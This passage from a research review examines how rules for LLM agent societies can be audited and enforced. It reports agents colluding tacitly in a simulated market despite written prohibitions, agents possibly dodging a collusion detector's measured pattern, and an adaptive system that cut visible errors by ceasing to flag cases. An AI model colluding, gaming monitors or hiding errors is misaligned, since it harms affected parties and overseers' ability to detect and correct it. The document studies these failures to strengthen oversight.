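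The lake can serve as a second record if someone independent measures its stock. Below the cap, the doubling formula gives the total catch as this month's stock minus half of next month's. Suppose the village's monitor finds 56 tons at the start of month 3. The agents must have caught 60 − 28 = 32 tons, although the log records only 30. At least one agent therefore exceeded its limit, which contradicts the claim. The auditor can't tell which one without a separate record of each landing, and the calculation fails if the fish did not exactly double.

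The check stops working when the lake is full, because an independent record can reveal a violation only if the violation changes it. With 100 tons in the lake and a limit of six tons each, the agents may legally catch 30 tons in total. But they could catch 50 and the lake would still return to 100, so an auditor could miss 20 tons of illegal fishing even with perfect measurements of the stock.

### Sanctions that can be traced to a rule

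*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment with auditable rules for LLM agents. Two agents ran competing firms in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Both firms could make the same two products, and they could collude without exchanging a message by each specialising in a different one.

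The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a fixed prohibition, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a constitution, though it had no procedure for amendment. The third used a governance graph, a public map of each firm's possible statuses and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and could return to good standing by changing its behaviour.

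Enforcement worked as follows:

1. Before the first round, the program published a manifest, a machine-readable file with the graph, the penalties and the procedure for applying them.
2. Each round, a detector called the Oracle applied fixed thresholds to public figures such as output and market share. It used no language model.
3. If the figures suggested collusion, the Oracle opened a case with the evidence.
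4. A program called the Controller checked that the manifest allowed the proposed sanction, applied it and logged it.

Fines were between 35% and 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Three models from 2025 played in all six possible pairings, including each model with itself. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each pairing.

| Result | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Governance graph |
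| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Average collusion fell in all six pairings under the graph. The prohibition made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions don't bind agents when collusion is profitable.

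The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The Oracle triggered sanctions based partly on concentration and specialisation, the same measures that define the collusion score. Firms under the graph also received notices to diversify across products. They may have learned to avoid the measured pattern without competing much harder in other ways. Lower profits don't settle this, because either fines or competition could have reduced them. The graph also added regular feedback and financial penalties together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

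The records are better evidence of traceability. Each log entry identifies the case, the permitted move and the manifest in force, so an auditor could trace any of the 427 fines to the market figures and the rule behind it. Every manifest has two digests, one computed from the file's exact bytes and the other from its content alone. Reformatting the file changes only the first, which helps an auditor tell a change of layout from a change of rule. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no outside audit of the log.

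The experiment doesn't test revision of the rules, because nobody could propose or adopt an amendment during a run. The researchers tried several sets of penalties, chose one and fixed its digest before the reported runs. This is good practice, because it stops anyone from adjusting the rules after seeing the results. The researchers leave rules for updating the institution safely to future work.

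In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) say that the graph stays fixed while agents act under it. They also compare a graph with two standings, which needs about three parameters, to one with four, which needs at least eighteen. The larger graph can treat a small offence differently from a serious one, but auditors would find it harder to verify.

### A test before every change

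Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, studied a system that does change its instructions. The setting is a lender's compliance check, which decides whether to flag an alert about a client. Partway through the simulation, a supervisor reinterprets the rule, for example by raising the ownership threshold for a flag from 25% to 40%, and the system has to adapt.

Akhtyamov allows changes only to the harness, meaning the agent's instructions, its use of tools and the way its checks fit together. The underlying model must stay fixed, because nobody can break down a change to its weights into named edits. Each proposed change must pass a gate, which requires it to significantly reduce the kind of error that prompted it, as measured on past cases, and to spoil no more than 0.5% of the answers that were already right. The gate writes each decision to a hash-chained log before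 any change takes effect.

One log entry shows what an auditor would see. The system was producing too many false alarms, and one proposal was to stop flagging people on official lists. This would have removed 287 false alarms but made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong. The gate rejected the change and recorded the reason. Later in the same run, it accepted a change that calculated ownership along the whole chain of companies.

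A comparison system accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Reviewers saw every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so most wrongly cleared cases stayed hidden, and the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging cases.

| Over 90 runs | With the gate | Visible errors only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes accepted | 144 | 550 |
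| Accepted changes that increased errors on separate test cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended up missing more than 10% of cases they should have flagged | 0 | 49 |

The zero in the third row is weaker evidence than it looks. The separate test cases came from the same stream as the gate's own cases, so a change that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The difference between the two systems is more informative. But neither the agent nor the program that proposed changes was a language model, and the available edits were limited, so the experiment can't show how well the gate would handle free text from an LLM.

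All 540 logs from the experiment passed verification. Six versions of the system adapted during the simulation, with 90 runs each, so the 540 must include the logs from the version that accepted 309 harmful changes. A log can therefore be reliable even when the decisions it records are bad.

The gate also has to test changes against the new rule. When it used answers that were correct under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exact solution 470 times. A person therefore has to write the new rule as a program that relabels the past cases. If that program is wrong, the gate will favour changes that fit the mistake. In the hardest scenario, the gate also blocked the right solution in half the runs, because random errors pushed the solution over the 0.5% tolerance.

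Akhtyamov distinguishes auditing a change from reproducing the system's behaviour. The log can show which instructions changed, what test they passed and what approved their deployment. In the simulation this was always the gate, because there was no human approval step. Running the same instructions again may still give a different result if an outside provider has updated the model, the settings have changed or a tool returns different data. To reproduce behaviour, an operator would have to fix the model version and settings and save the tools' responses. Akhtyamov also recommends a standard set of test prompts, which could reveal a change in the model.

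Suppose a provider updates the fishery agents' model after month 2. The limit is still six tons and the digest of the rulebook is the same, but the agents may now fish or vote differently. The auditor can still prove that the vote was three to two, but may be unable to reproduce that result by rerunning the debate. The contrasting outcomes in Emergence World suggest that a model update could matter more than an amendment, yet an amendment log that leaves out the model version would not record the update.

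### Drift and frequent revision

Formal revision is easier to audit than drift because it leaves a record of the proposal, the vote and the date. When the fishers gradually started taking eleven tons under a limit of ten, nobody proposed a change, so an amendment log would show none. The catch records could show the new practice, but not who started it or whether the others agreed.

Drift can also start with a bad summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, describe how an instruction not to delete files outside one folder might turn into an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files" as agents pass it on. They propose storing each rule with a signature, a version number, a scope and an expiry date, and blocking important actions by agents that don't have the current version. An agent that tried to submit its catch under version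 1 in month 2 would have to fetch version 2 first. Fetching it would show that the agent had received the new limit, but not that it had interpreted the limit correctly.

Frequent revision gives voters more texts to understand, even though software can find the right version among a hundred as easily as among two. It also shortens the record under each version. An auditor has twelve months of catches from which to judge a limit that lasts a year, but only one month of catches if the limit changes monthly.

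Rules can also interact. Suppose the lake holds 60 tons and five agents may catch four tons each, so they take 20 of the 30 tons that the lake can sustain. One proposal gives newcomers eight tons in total, and another raises the limit for the original agents to five tons each. Either change alone would keep the catch below 30 tons, but together they allow 33. An auditor who reviewed each amendment separately could approve both.

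*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) offers a way to prevent this. A single decision-maker sees the whole system and checks each proposal against conditions that must always hold. Every decision produces exactly one log entry, and each refusal includes the condition the proposal would have broken. In the fishery, the decision-maker would accept whichever proposal came first and refuse the other. Sterling warns that the system will enforce a badly written condition just as strictly, so someone still has to check that the conditions are right.

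It is unclear whether the better records from formal revision outweigh the extra work for auditors. No published study seems to have measured how often auditors reach the right conclusion when rules are fixed and when they change. Zhao proposes planting known violations, deleting some of the records and then measuring how accurate the verdicts are and how long each check takes, but hasn't run this test. The test could answer the question if half the logs came from societies that had revised their rules.

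Until someone does this, limiting what agents can change seems a reasonable precaution. Akhtyamov notes that the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Artikis's 24 rulebooks would suit this approach, since an auditor could examine all of them before the agents start voting. Nobody can list every law an LLM agent might write, so an auditor could approve in advance the tests that new laws must pass, but would have to examine the laws themselves after they are written.
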